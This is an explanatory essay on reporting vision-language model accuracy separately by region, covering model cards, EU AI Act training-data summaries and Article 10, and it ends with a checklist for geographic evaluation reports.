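Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each group or condition, as well as overall. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made it a central part of their 2019 proposal for model cards, short documents that accompany a model and explain its intended use, testing and limits. They recommended reporting results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. Combinations matter for test sets such as Dollar Street, where region and income overlap.

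Model cards are now common, but many models still lack one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a review of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which 44.2% of models had a model card.

The leading developers publish model cards or longer documents called system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists the areas tested, including software engineering, multimodal tasks and multilingual work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the pre-training data by type, such as web documents, code, images and video. Results by type of task can't reveal a gap between places, because an image score may combine photographs from Oslo and Ouagadougou. A limited search found no accuracy figures by region for either model, which is only weak evidence that none exist.

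### What developers publish about training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. They must follow a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One stated aim is to help companies judge how diverse the training data is for the models they build on.

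The form covers geography in two places. Developers must describe national or regional characteristics of the data as a whole, but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. They must also describe the geographical characteristics of what their own crawlers collected from the web, with no such exception. A separate field covers languages, with a focus on the EU's official ones. The form does not require counts by country, and the European Commission explicitly does not require the exact mix of sources.

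OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal about places. OpenAI used more than a billion images and describes the data as multilingual with strong English coverage. Its statement that the data "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage" is a goal, not a measurement. The field for crawled content lists kinds of material, such as educational and government pages, but no geographical characteristics.

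The form also requires a list of the web domains that supplied the most content. OpenAI instead gives categories such as "region-specific portals". With the domain names, readers could have at least roughly counted the sites with national endings such as .ng for Nigeria or .br for Brazil.

The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open-weight model from Switzerland, provide more useful information, although they give no regional breakdown either. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names image datasets that anyone can examine, including a version of DataComp-1B with new captions. Basu and colleagues found that the original captions refer to Europe about ten times as often as to Africa.

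That ratio is only a rough guide to what Apertus learned from. The developers report using at most a billion images, so they probably left out part of the collection, and the new captions may omit place names. They also used other image datasets, including one with 100 million Chinese image-text pairs. The text data covers more than 1,000 languages, but in proportion to how common each is on the web, so languages that are rare online are also rare in the training data.

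A useful description can be short. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the developers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional comment field to explain that its data draws on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to lack a required one. It grades the summaries on transparency and usefulness, giving GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. The grades cover the whole document, so a high grade doesn't mean that a developer described where its data comes from.

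In its notes on *Claude Opus 5*, the lab states that Anthropic describes the relevant characteristics of its data in general terms or not at all. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement could lead to more complete summaries, but even a complete summary does not have to include the counts needed to test pre-training frequency.

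### EU rules on data for a particular place

The AI Act has a more direct rule about geography, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to use training and test data that suit the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where a system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. The data must also be sufficiently representative. Developers must check for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and for gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

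The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced these later dates, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

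Many uses of vision-language models will probably fall outside Article 10. An app that names items on a kitchen shelf is unlikely to be high-risk, even if it works much worse in poor homes. A tool that helps officials check where an asylum seeker's photographs were taken would probably be high-risk.

The wording is also weak in that case because, if German officials use the tool, its geographical setting is arguably Germany, even if the photographs come from Eritrea or Afghanistan. The requirement for representative data is more helpful because it depends on the system's purpose and the people it affects. But Article 10 governs data, so it sets no minimum accuracy for photographs from any country.

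The 2026 amendments also make some bias tests easier. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to developers and users of other AI systems, with the same safeguards. This could help a developer test whether a person's appearance changes a model's guess about location, as Niccoli and colleagues did with edited images.

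### A reporting checklist

A report on accuracy by place should first explain what the model is for, since that determines whether high accuracy is good for the people in the photographs. It should then give the following:

1. Places tested: name every city and country, and list the members of each regional group. An "Africa" score based on Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa shows little about Chad.
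2. Images per place: count different images, not repeated answers to the same one. With 400 images, a city's accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. At the $1.08 an image that GeoDE cost, 400 images from each of 60 cities would cost about $26,000, though reaching photographers in more cities could raise the price.
3. Source of the images: explain who took them, when, with what kind of camera and in which parts of the city.
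4. Intervals: give one for each place and one for each gap, and make clear whether the conclusion covers only the places tested or others like them.
5. Weighting: explain whether the average counts images, cities or residents equally, and publish the results for each place so that readers can use other weights.
6. Over-prediction: show how often the model named each place next to how often that place occurs in the test. Include the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.
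7. Refusals: give the refusal rate for each place, and report accuracy both with refusals as errors and without them.
8. Training-data counts: publish the number of examples for each place and the method of counting, including the share of captions that mention no place. If the data is secret, name the proxy and explain what else it measures.
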